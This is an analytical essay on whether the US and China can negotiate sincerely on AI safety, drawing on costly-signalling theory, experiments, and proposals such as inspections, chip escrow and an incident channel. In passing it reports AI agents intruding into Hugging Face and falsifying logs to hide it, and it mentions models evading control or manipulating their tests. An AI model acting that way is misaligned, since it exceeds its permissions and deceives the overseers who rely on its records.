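A demand about export controls is weak evidence of whether Beijing is sincere. In a hypothetical case, an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is sincere. She expects a bluffing government to bring up export controls 90 percent of the time and a sincere one to do so 80 percent of the time. If Beijing brings them up, she should lower her estimate to about 47 percent.

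China's sincerity is easier to judge from what it does after Washington refuses to loosen chip controls. The September session reportedly left those controls out, and the Chinese readout from Shenzhen still included a pledge to cooperate on AI three days after Washington had tightened them. This is evidence against the charge that China comes to these talks only for chips, but it is modest because China gives up little by attending a meeting or repeating a pledge.

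Critics also infer a lot from who attends. R Street criticizes Beijing for sending diplomats instead of engineers to the first talks, and Washington for putting its Treasury in charge of the new ones. Anyone who takes the Chinese choice as a sign of bad faith should take the American choice the same way. Both may show only which agency had the most influence at the time.

American diplomats also complain that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. This could mean that China did not care about the climate, or only that it cared more about Taiwan. The motive may matter less to American planners than the precedent, which suggests that Beijing could also close an AI channel in a crisis, when both sides would need it most.

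### Signs of real concern on both sides

Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden official, suggests that China's stated worries are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". Some Chinese commentary fits that description. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, Zhong Yan (2026) blames American neglect of safety for the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But he also tells his Chinese readers that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and asks leading AI companies everywhere to develop their models cautiously.

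Qiushi went further on 16 November 2026, the day Washington tightened its chip rules. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The phrase usually means runaway self-improvement by AI systems, though some Chinese readers take Qiushi's term, 智能爆发, as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

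This is better evidence than a speech at the United Nations, because Party officials read Qiushi for guidance, and a government that was only posing for foreigners would have less reason to alarm its own officials. Still, Qiushi's editors know that foreigners translate it. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the article does not call for slowing down. In May, Qiushi also published Yu Xiaohui's (2026) *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"), in which Yu presented faster AI development as a strategic question for China. In June, its website carried Yang's essay, in which Yang wrote that AI is no "digital life" and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgment. The November article may mark a shift in the Party's thinking, or Qiushi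 may just be printing more than one opinion.

Chinese scientists have been blunter. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told 人民日报 (2026), the Party's main newspaper, that he would rather slow down a little than lead humanity into irreversible danger. A sceptic would point out that he placed the greatest responsibility on developed countries with advanced technology, and that China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). But Zeng said much the same at a forum in Beijing in July. The news site Guancha (观察者网) quoted him in *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) as saying that the risk of AI causing human extinction "has always existed".

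In London in April, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Western colleagues in signing a statement warning that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill might within a year gain some of the cyberattack methods that only states now have. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) summarises the statement. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows what three Chinese scientists have said over several years and finds their concerns reasonable but somewhat fuzzy in the details. That fuzziness is some evidence of sincerity, since a script for foreign audiences would probably be tidier.

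Chinese companies have done less than the scientists ask. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year.

The evidence of American concern is at least as strong, and much of it is aimed at American companies. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. Because the bill would imprison American engineers, it is hard to see as a plan to contain China. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI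 development in November. At least one Chinese outlet has treated such warnings as sincere. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in September on AI as an alien kind of mind, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) said he had "frankly admitted" that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems.

But the people who sound most worried are not the ones negotiating. Zeng does not decide what Beijing will sign, and Sanders does not speak for Donald Trump, who has resisted calls to slow down. Their sincerity shows that an agreement has supporters in both countries, but not that either government would abide by it.

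### Whether anything could refute the charges

Dodge and Hochberg write that China will join an AI agreement only to the extent that its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. Nothing Beijing did would contradict this, because someone who believed it could take a refusal to sign as a wish to avoid limits, a signature as a plan to cheat, and a clean inspection as a sign that the evidence was well hidden. McGuire expects Beijing to refuse any meaningful limit, so a reader who accepted both essays would see bad faith confirmed whether Beijing refused or signed.

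Chinese critics who accuse the United States of negotiating insincerely can fit evidence to their view just as easily. They can interpret tighter chip controls as containment, a proposed cap as an attempt to freeze China in second place, and an offer to sell more chips as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent. If American laboratories slowed down voluntarily, a determined sceptic could say they had waited until their lead was safe.

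Defenders of this suspicion reasonably reply that a competent deceiver tries to look sincere, so one should not expect proof of bad faith, and that trusting the wrong government could be disastrous. This is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence about what Beijing or Washington intends. Someone who would reject a treaty over even a one-in-five chance of cheating is making a judgment about the stakes, and should weigh that risk against the danger of having no limits at all.

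McGuire's version would be weaker if China, while it still hoped to catch up, accepted a burdensome limit, for example by halting a leading Chinese company's training run on safety grounds or by letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. The containment charge would also be weaker if Washington accepted a rule that kept American laboratories from extending their lead. The narrower charge, that safety talks are a way to steal secrets, is easier to answer. The Economist article describes an arrangement in which both countries adopt the same safety tests and each keeps its own results, and an American government that proposed this could hardly be trying to get China's data.

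Such tests work only if a government decides beforehand what would change its mind. Otherwise each side's precautions can keep the other suspicious. If Washington followed McGuire's advice and tightened controls during the talks, Chinese officials would see this as containment and might return to the subject of chips, which McGuire already counts as a sign of bad faith.

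## The view that costly steps can prove a willingness to negotiate

People who take this view agree with the sceptics that statements and attendance at meetings prove little. But they think a government can show good faith by sending costly signals, which are steps that a government negotiating in bad faith would be unlikely to take.

### How a step separates a sincere government from a bluffer

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note, and it may be only cheap talk. An index is evidence that observers think a government could not easily fake, because it comes from the government's real abilities or intentions. An announcement by Beijing that a laboratory had stopped a training run would be a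 signal, while a sharp fall in the data centre's electricity use would be an index. Jervis added that deceivers also manipulate indices once they know what outsiders are watching. The laboratory might, for example, move the run to another site.

Later writers mostly use "signal" for both, and ask how much a sincere government and a bluffing one would each give up to send one. Suppose a sincere government values an AI agreement at 10, in arbitrary units. A bluffing government wants only the side effects of the talks, such as a few months' delay, which it values at 4. The rival refuses to negotiate until the proposer takes some step, which costs both kinds of government the same. If the step costs 3, both will take it and the rival learns nothing. If it costs 6, the sincere government still gains 4 but the bluffer would lose 2, so only the sincere one will take it. If it costs 11, neither will.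 Any cost between 4 and 10 therefore lets the rival tell them apart.

This works only because the sincere government wants the outcome more than the bluffer does. A government that plans to sign and cheat may want the agreement even more than the sincere one, since it would get its rival's restraint without restraining itself. Suppose it values the agreement at 12. It would then take any step the sincere government would take. Requiring a more burdensome step only makes things worse, because at a burden of 11 the sincere government would refuse while the cheat would still accept.

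The step would have to harm a cheating government more than a sincere one. Opening sites to inspection might do this, if inspectors could find violations. A sincere government might lose 2 through disruption and exposed secrets. A cheat might lose 13, because it would have to abandon its hidden work or let the inspectors find it. After these losses, the sincere government would still gain 8 from the agreement, and the cheat would lose 1.

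Dodge and Hochberg claim that Beijing would sign an agreement and cheat, while the Chinese fear is that Washington would accept limits and then break out of them from a position of strength. Both suspicions describe the government that values the agreement at 12, and neither Beijing nor Washington can dispel them just by taking a costly step.

### Paying now, later or only for a broken promise

James Fearon's 1997 article "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" divides costly signals into two kinds. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its word, for example by making a public commitment that voters or allies would punish it for abandoning.

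Quek (2020) argued in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that this list was incomplete. A cost can fall now or later, and may or may not depend on what the government does afterwards, which makes four combinations. Quek called the two missing kinds installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall later whatever the government does, like the yearly expense of maintaining a foreign base. A government pays reducible costs now but can recover them by keeping its word.

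In AI negotiations, a government could sink costs by paying to build an inspection centre, or tie its hands by publicly promising to sign a cap on training runs. It could take on installment costs by funding inspections every year, or accept a reducible cost by leaving a deposit with a neutral country. The deposit and the public promise are more useful against a cheat, because how much the government loses depends on whether it complies. A deposit of 13 that the holder returns only after the government complies would cost a sincere government little and cancel the cheat's gain of 12.

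Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives reasons to think that public promises of restraint bind governments less well than the threats Fearon wrote about. This weakens what looks like the easiest option, since an honest government loses nothing by making a promise. Voters may punish a leader who threatens a rival and backs down, because it makes the country look weak. They have less reason to punish one who breaks a promise to that rival, and Yoder cites experiments in which the penalty for breaking assurances was weaker than the penalty for backing down from threats, or absent. Allies could impose a penalty instead, but only if they disapproved of the breach and were in a position to pull away. American allies that also distrust China might not mind much if Washington dropped a promise to Beijing. China's leaders face no competitive elections, and nationalists at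 home would hardly object if they broke a promise to Washington.

### How much one step should change a belief

In practice, a step rarely separates sincere governments from bluffers completely. A sincere government may refuse it because of opposition at home, and a bluffer may take it because it misjudges how much it will lose. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is sincere, and expects 90 percent of sincere governments and 20 percent of bluffers to take a particular step. Out of 100 such governments, 27 of the 30 sincere ones and 14 of the 70 bluffers would take it. So if Beijing takes the step, the chance that it is sincere rises to 27 in 41, or about 66 percent.

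That may still not be enough. If Washington would gain 10 from a good deal and lose 20 from being cheated, signing is worthwhile only if the chance that Beijing is sincere is at least two-thirds, where the expected gain equals the expected loss. The current estimate of 66 percent is just below that, so Washington should not sign yet, even though Beijing is probably sincere.

A second step with the same odds would raise the estimate to about 90 percent. But this assumes the two steps are independent, meaning a bluffer who took the first is no more likely than other bluffers to take the second. If both steps also helped Beijing in a tariff dispute, the 14 bluffers who took the first might take the second as readily as sincere governments would. Washington's estimate would then stay at 66 percent.

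Declining the step also affects beliefs, and it can make a sincere government look like a bluffer. In this example, 3 sincere governments and 56 bluffers would decline, so a refusal would lower the estimated chance of sincerity from 30 percent to about 5 percent. A government that asks for a step its rival cannot take for domestic reasons may therefore misread the refusal and give up a good agreement. Beijing could make the same calculations about Washington.

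### Building trust in small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to produce such a series of steps, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a small concession in advance, explains that it is part of an effort to reduce tension, and carries it out on schedule whether or not the rival has agreed to respond. It invites the rival to reciprocate without insisting on how, and continues for a while even if the rival does nothing. The steps must be easy to check and must leave the government able to defend itself. They should vary in kind and grow only as the rival reciprocates.

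Several of these rules strengthen the evidence. Announcing a step in advance makes it harder for a rival to dismiss it as an accident or a budget cut. Steps of different kinds are more likely to provide independent evidence. Osgood's rule about self-defence limits the harm from misplaced trust, but it may also keep the steps easy for a bluffer to copy.

In a 2000 article, "Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation", and his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Andrew Kydd worked out how large the early steps should be. In his model, two states meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of its partner, while a hostile state has the opposite preference. Neither knows which kind it is facing. If the first meeting matters too little, hostile states cooperate in it to set up a bigger betrayal in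 the second, but if it matters too much, benign states are afraid to cooperate. Kydd showed that there is always some level in between at which only benign states cooperate, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned this model into a game played for money. In the second round, two benign players earned $1 each if both cooperated and $0.33 each if both defected. If only one player cooperated, that player got nothing and the defector got $0.67 if benign or $1 if hostile. The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by a weight that ranged from 0.2 to 2.

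With these payoffs, the width of Kydd's middle range depends on how likely each player is to be benign. If the chance is one in three, only benign players should cooperate in the first round when that round's weight is between about 0.67 and 2. If the chance is one in ten, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. A suitable first step always exists in theory, but where distrust is deepest, a government would have to judge the step's size almost exactly without knowing how its rival values the outcome.

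The experiment had 321 participants, nearly all Purdue University undergraduates, and produced 8,046 observations. Each player was told their own type, benign or hostile, and the odds that their partner was benign. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned $0.50 for a correct guess. The results partly support Kydd. Benign players made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first round when that round had a weight of 0.2, but nearly 85 percent when it had a weight of 2. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate with each other in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

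But they reached it much less often than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, two benign players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that initial distrust matters in practice, although in Kydd's theory it should not. Ministers may behave differently from students playing for a dollar, but they would also have less information, since nobody would tell them the odds or the payoffs.

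### Steps proposed for AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies this theory to AI. It sorts possible steps by the four kinds of cost. Public commitments to test AI models, or votes in international bodies, would tie a government's hands. Licensing rules and large test facilities would be sunk costs. Long-term verification, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres, would be installment costs. Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, would be a reducible cost.

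Governments have many such steps to choose from, but some would reveal little about their willingness to limit AI. Good test facilities and models that a government can understand would be expensive to build, but a government that was bluffing and wanted to win an AI race would want them too. Accounting for chips would reveal more, because it is a greater burden for a government that plans to hide some.

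CSET also warns that a signal may harm its sender in unintended ways. When Washington promotes "democratic AI", built around human rights and privacy, it risks alienating partners that do not share those values and inviting charges of hypocrisy. Such a campaign could prove a commitment to those values and still persuade Beijing that American AI policy is directed against China.

Patell and Guest (2026) give the most detailed set of options in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if it alone had extremely powerful AI. A rival that feared such a threat might start a war to prevent it, so reassurance would also benefit the United States. This promise raises the same commitment problem as an offer to cap training runs, although the two are different.

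They find that sunk costs cannot provide this reassurance. A restrained America would accept such costs to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive America would accept higher ones, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate its rival later. The aggressive America is like the cheat who values the agreement at 12 when the sincere government values it at 10. Installment costs cannot provide the reassurance either, for the same reason.

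A penalty for breaking the promise can work if it is larger than the gain from domination. In the simplest version of the model, both aggressive and restrained governments then make the promise and keep it. The penalty changes what a government will do without proving its intentions, so the rival never learns which kind of government it faces, but it doesn't need to know. However, the gains from overwhelming power could exceed any penalty that Washington would realistically accept.

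Patell and Guest also consider the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive later, through an election or a change of mind. In their model, a rival refrains from attacking only if that chance is no greater than its loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 50 from domination, it will tolerate a chance of up to 20 percent. Even a sincere president might therefore fail to reassure Beijing, because an aggressive successor could win the next election.

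Their nearer-term options are mostly institutional. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could get fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI, and a law could require the president to consult it before using force. The wording of that law would matter, because one earlier bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, and a quick attack with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

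Patell and Guest also describe an escrow arrangement in which the United States would house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The deposit would be a reducible cost with no set return date, so an aggressive government could not just wait to get its chips back. But it might still use its new power to take them by force, and chips that seem valuable today could matter little to a country that powerful AI had made much richer.

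Patell and Guest concede that escrow is far outside current policy and that no single measure would be enough, so they propose using several together. Their paper covers only American promises and leaves to later research how other countries could adapt these steps. China has no legislature that independently checks its leaders, so stronger war-powers laws there would reassure few Americans. Both countries could, however, place chips abroad or admit foreign inspectors.

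### Grading five possible steps

Five steps that Washington or Beijing might take differ in what a sincere government would give up by taking them, how much a rival could see and how easily the government could undo them.

| Step | Cost to a sincere government | What the rival can see | How the government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge to join a treaty | Low until the rival accepts | The words | Withdraw it and lose some reputation |
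| Invitation to inspectors | Moderate, from disruption and exposed secrets | Whatever the inspectors may visit | End the visits, though inspectors keep what they have learned |
| Published safety rules | Low | The text, but not always the practice | Issue new rules |
| Paused training run | High in a close race | Little without monitoring | Restart within hours |
| Relaxed chip controls | High, because the rival gains compute | Licences and deliveries | Stop new sales, though delivered chips stay |

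Published safety rules are the weakest evidence that a government is willing to negotiate. A government may want them anyway to protect its own citizens, and one that is bluffing could publish the same text. The rules would be stronger evidence if they restricted something the government clearly wanted to do, and if outsiders could tell whether anyone followed them.

A conditional pledge to join a treaty also takes little effort to make, but it is risky for a bluffer because the rival may accept. Suppose Beijing announced that it would join a cap on training runs as soon as Washington did, and Washington agreed. If Beijing had been bluffing, it would have to sign or back out in public. This works only if the pledge specifies the limit, the date and the means of checking, because a bluffer could get out of a vague pledge by objecting to the details later.

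Pausing a training run can be a real sacrifice that nobody else can see. A laboratory may also pause because of a fault, or stop one run while starting another elsewhere. A pause would be much stronger evidence of good faith if the government announced it in advance, as Osgood recommended, and let outsiders confirm it.

Relaxed chip controls would be more visible and harder to reverse, since Washington could not easily recover chips that had reached China. But Yoder notes that the receiver of such a signal often cannot tell which issue the sender had in mind. Washington might approve sales to show that it was serious about AI safety, to help an American company or to settle a tariff dispute. Beijing's decision in November to extend its suspension of export curbs on metals used in chips is similarly ambiguous. Unlike the other four steps, relaxing chip controls could also make cheating harder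 to deter. If Beijing were planning to cheat, the extra compute would raise the value of cheating, perhaps from 12 to 15, and a loss of 13 from a later inspection would no longer deter it.

Inviting inspectors is the most reliable of these steps against a government that plans to cheat, because its cost depends most directly on what the government has to hide. It is also the hardest step for governments that fear espionage. An honest government with valuable secrets might find that inspections cost it 11 instead of 2, and would then refuse for reasons unrelated to cheating. A less intrusive inspection could lower the cost, as long as a government that planned to cheat would still fear it.

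### How people read costly steps

One objection is that the receiving government may misread the step. Its officials may draw a different inference from a rival's act than the one signalling theory prescribes, and experiments give some reason to expect this.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average scores.

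| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a small cost did no better than none. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may show that the sender is unwilling to bear the full cost, as Fearon had suspected. Reducible costs, the fourth kind, helped at both levels, which is mildly encouraging for deposits and escrow. The rows are hard to compare because scores varied a good deal even at zero cost. The participants judged a threat between imaginary countries, so the results may not apply to an offer of restraint from a rival they already distrust.

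Other evidence suggests that conciliatory steps are less convincing than hostile ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, participants took the mobilisation of even a small part of an army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not take the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Americans reacted the same way to AI, they would see one new Chinese data centre as a threat and would not be much reassured if China closed several.

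People's existing beliefs also affect what they learn. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most in response to costly signals, so the signals pushed opinion further apart. If American officials behaved the same way, a Chinese concession on AI would persuade those who already favoured talks and leave the rest unmoved.

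Most of these studies are of the public, and officials might do better. Quek reports that in an earlier study, a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. This suggests that officials notice costs but may make the same mistakes as the public despite their experience. Officials also decide in groups. In a large experiment by Kertzer and his co-authors, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less when they received new information. A cabinet might therefore be harder to persuade than its members would be separately.

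In the worked example, Washington thought that 20 percent of bluffers would take the step. If a suspicious official puts the figure at 60 percent, the same step raises the estimate from 30 percent to only 39 percent. The official could be right, but the sender can't fix the problem by choosing a step that requires a greater sacrifice, because the official may believe that a determined bluffer would take that step too.

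Defenders of costly steps reply that governments can reduce these misreadings by discussing in advance what a step would mean. CSET recommends that governments include costly signals in planning exercises and in talks with competitors, so that each side can clarify its assumptions. Washington might ask Beijing which American acts it would regard as a real sacrifice before taking any of them. A government that was bluffing would have reason to name whatever benefited it most, such as access to chips, so Washington would have to discount the answer somewhat, but it would still be better than guessing.

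Some attempts at reassurance could alarm even a rival that understood them perfectly. Patell and Guest note that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming. Beijing could believe the promise of restraint and still speed up its own programme because it had not expected such weapons before.

### Weakness and strength

Critics also say that a concession looks like weakness, and it can indeed weaken a government's bargaining position. A government that gives up 9 for a chance at an agreement reveals that it values the agreement at more than 9, and its rival may respond by demanding more. Yoder notes that rivals often have to bargain and reassure each other at the same time, although a government gains in bargaining by seeming hard to satisfy and has to seem easy to live with to reassure its rival. Beijing might want to convince Washington that it would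 honour a cap without showing how badly it wanted one.

Inspections partly avoid this problem. In the example, accepting them costs a sincere government only 2, so the rival learns that the government expects to comply but not how much more it would concede. Osgood's method also helps, because a government can keep its ability to retaliate and take larger steps only after the rival responds.

Patell and Guest answer a related complaint, that reassuring an adversary is an undeserved gift. They argue that reassurance is meant to protect the United States from a preventive war that would be very damaging even if the United States won. They point out that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war. This is a good answer to people who object to reassuring China at all, but it doesn't show that any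 given concession is worth making.

Another objection is that a leading state can take steps that prove little because it loses little by taking them. If the United States were far enough ahead, it might lose only 1 from a six-month pause, and a bluffing government that valued talks at 4 would accept that loss. China would be right to discount such a pause. A country that is behind can also make offers that prove little. If China's largest training run used 3 units of compute, it would lose nothing for some time by promising not to exceed 10, whatever it planned to do once it could reach that limit.

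The usual reply is to judge a step by how much the particular government taking it would lose. The leading country could accept a limit that lets its rival catch up, and the country behind could accept a limit on the training runs it can already carry out. Inspections would test both countries, because what a government loses by accepting them depends more on what it is hiding than on whether it is ahead or behind.

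Cooperation is also weaker evidence of good faith when it comes from a government whose power is growing. Yoder argues that a rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, even if its aims are hostile, because a stronger rival could otherwise block its rise. His example is China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with American-led institutions gave Americans little evidence of what it would do later. Patell and Guest apply the same doubt to the United States, which could become far more powerful through AI. Each government can see itself as the one about to fall behind, and so has a reason to discount its rival's present restraint.

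Repeating the steps offers some protection, because a government that must renew its invitation to inspectors every year shows its rival when its intentions change. But Quek's participants gave only limited credit to future costs. Patell and Guest add that a rival may not need a permanent guarantee. If Beijing expected to close the gap in three years, it would need to believe in American restraint only for that long. That would make reassurance much easier, unless Washington also expected its lead to last only three years and decided to use it before then.

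## The view that talks should start with warnings and parallel promises

Some people would begin with steps that are safe even if the rival is insincere, because steps that require a sacrifice are hard to choose and easy to misread. If Washington warns Beijing that an American AI system has escaped its developer's control, and Beijing never gives a similar warning, Washington has lost little. Supporters want such steps mainly to prevent accidents. They also expect to learn from them, since each government would gradually build a record that the other could judge.

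The idea has backers in both countries. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published an essay calling for small practical steps instead of grand bargains. Another of its essays suggests starting with misuse of AI by groups outside government, which threatens both countries. Even Chris McGuire, who doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, according to VOA.

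### Hotlines and rules for ships

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary, usually non-binding step that reduces secrecy or the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. Lawfare notes that in the United States such measures do not need Congress's approval. This makes them equally quick to adopt and to abandon.

An article in War on the Rocks (2026) judges the new US-China arrangements by this modest standard and cites Cold War precedents. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The hotline led in 1987 to an agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which since 2013 have also handled cyber crises. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes these round-the-clock centres as a common model for an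 AI channel. They mostly exchange routine notices, such as advance warning of missile launches, so the staff at each end know the line works before they need it.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 governed conduct as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. Under the agreement, captains had to keep a safe distance from ships they were watching, signal their manoeuvres and avoid simulating attacks. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. Neither navy had to trust the other, because a captain could see whether the ship alongside was following the rules, and the two navies met every year to review complaints.

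War on the Rocks adds that once rivals share expectations about behaviour, a departure from them can give early warning. This happened under the Vienna Document, an agreement by which states in Europe and North America exchange military information. In February 2022 Ukraine used the agreement's procedures to ask Russia why it had troops near their border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks. Its silence was informative, though satellite pictures had already shown the troops and the agreement did not stop them. In 2023 Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its forces under the document.

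### Promises each side would keep anyway

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own country's systems safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does, so there would be no agreement for either to break. The two would also compare how they test for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

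Sheehan does not expect these talks to create trust. But he thinks that when officials say they take a risk very seriously, their counterparts can often tell from the discussion whether they have put real thought into it. A delegation that had to explain how a test works, and what happened when a model failed it, could not rely on a prepared statement. Washington would mostly learn whether Beijing understands the danger, and a government that understands it could still plan to cheat.

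In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a parallel promise. On their account, Biden and Xi each already thought it wise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and neither made his commitment conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

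Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* suggests that the statement was harder to obtain, since it took more than a year to negotiate. Beijing was sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing with Washington would reveal a difference between China and Russia. Both accounts could be right if the policy itself required no sacrifice from Beijing but announcing it alongside an American president did. The statement would then be some evidence that Beijing was willing to be seen cooperating, but almost none that it would accept a limit it did not already want.

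Parallel promises can also hide disagreement. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has urged the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Without one, each could allow a different degree of machine autonomy and still claim to be keeping the same promise.

### Restraint out of self-interest

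*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) also calls for the two governments to discuss slowing frontier AI. The Center argues that they don't need to trust each other, only to understand how dangerous a loss of control would be. The Communist Party's main interest is staying in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The Center thinks Beijing is probably more afraid of an American laboratory rushing out a model than of a Chinese laboratory doing so. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to learn about American safeguards.

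The Center also proposes that both countries publish their research on controlling AI systems. Even if only the Americans published theirs, they might benefit, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer.

Slowing down alone is riskier than slowing down together. Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also restrained. But she thinks the two governments could agree on which catastrophes to avoid and when to slow down. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI systems do on their own, or increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If the signs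 showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of work would slow or stop.

If the governments choose the signs early, before either knows whose laboratory will reach one first, both have a reason to choose fairly. That reason weakens if one country is clearly ahead, because that country can expect to be the first to slow down. Someone would also have to measure the signs inside a rival's laboratories. Wagman, who used to chair a group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, says perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. Her pact would therefore require confidence in the checks, whereas issuing a warning or publishing a safety technique would not.

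### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel announced in September is the most concrete of these ideas, although there is no public sign that it was operating by early December. It could be used if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network while carrying out an unrelated task.

The company first has to notice, which may be difficult. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The hospital could easily find out first.

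Next, the company has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin find in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include") that neither country's companies now provide the information the channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, contains no duty to report to regulators and no deadline. The main federal testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million. Britain's equivalent has almost $90 million, though British developers released one notable model last year and American developers released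 59.

China has stricter rules, but several agencies share the job of applying them. Its internet regulator recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin note that China has no specialised central body for AI safety. Many of the country's most experienced technical people work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its records. In the hospital case, American officials might have no right to a report, while Chinese officials facing a similar accident at home could demand one but might struggle to assess it.

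A reporting rule also needs a deadline. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* suggests about 72 hours, in line with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company would then have until Thursday morning, which is far too long if Chinese officials think the hospital is under attack. Experts quoted by The Straits Times warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival was behind an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network. The two governments would probably need a very quick first notice that the agent was American and nobody had ordered the intrusion, followed by a full report within 72 hours.

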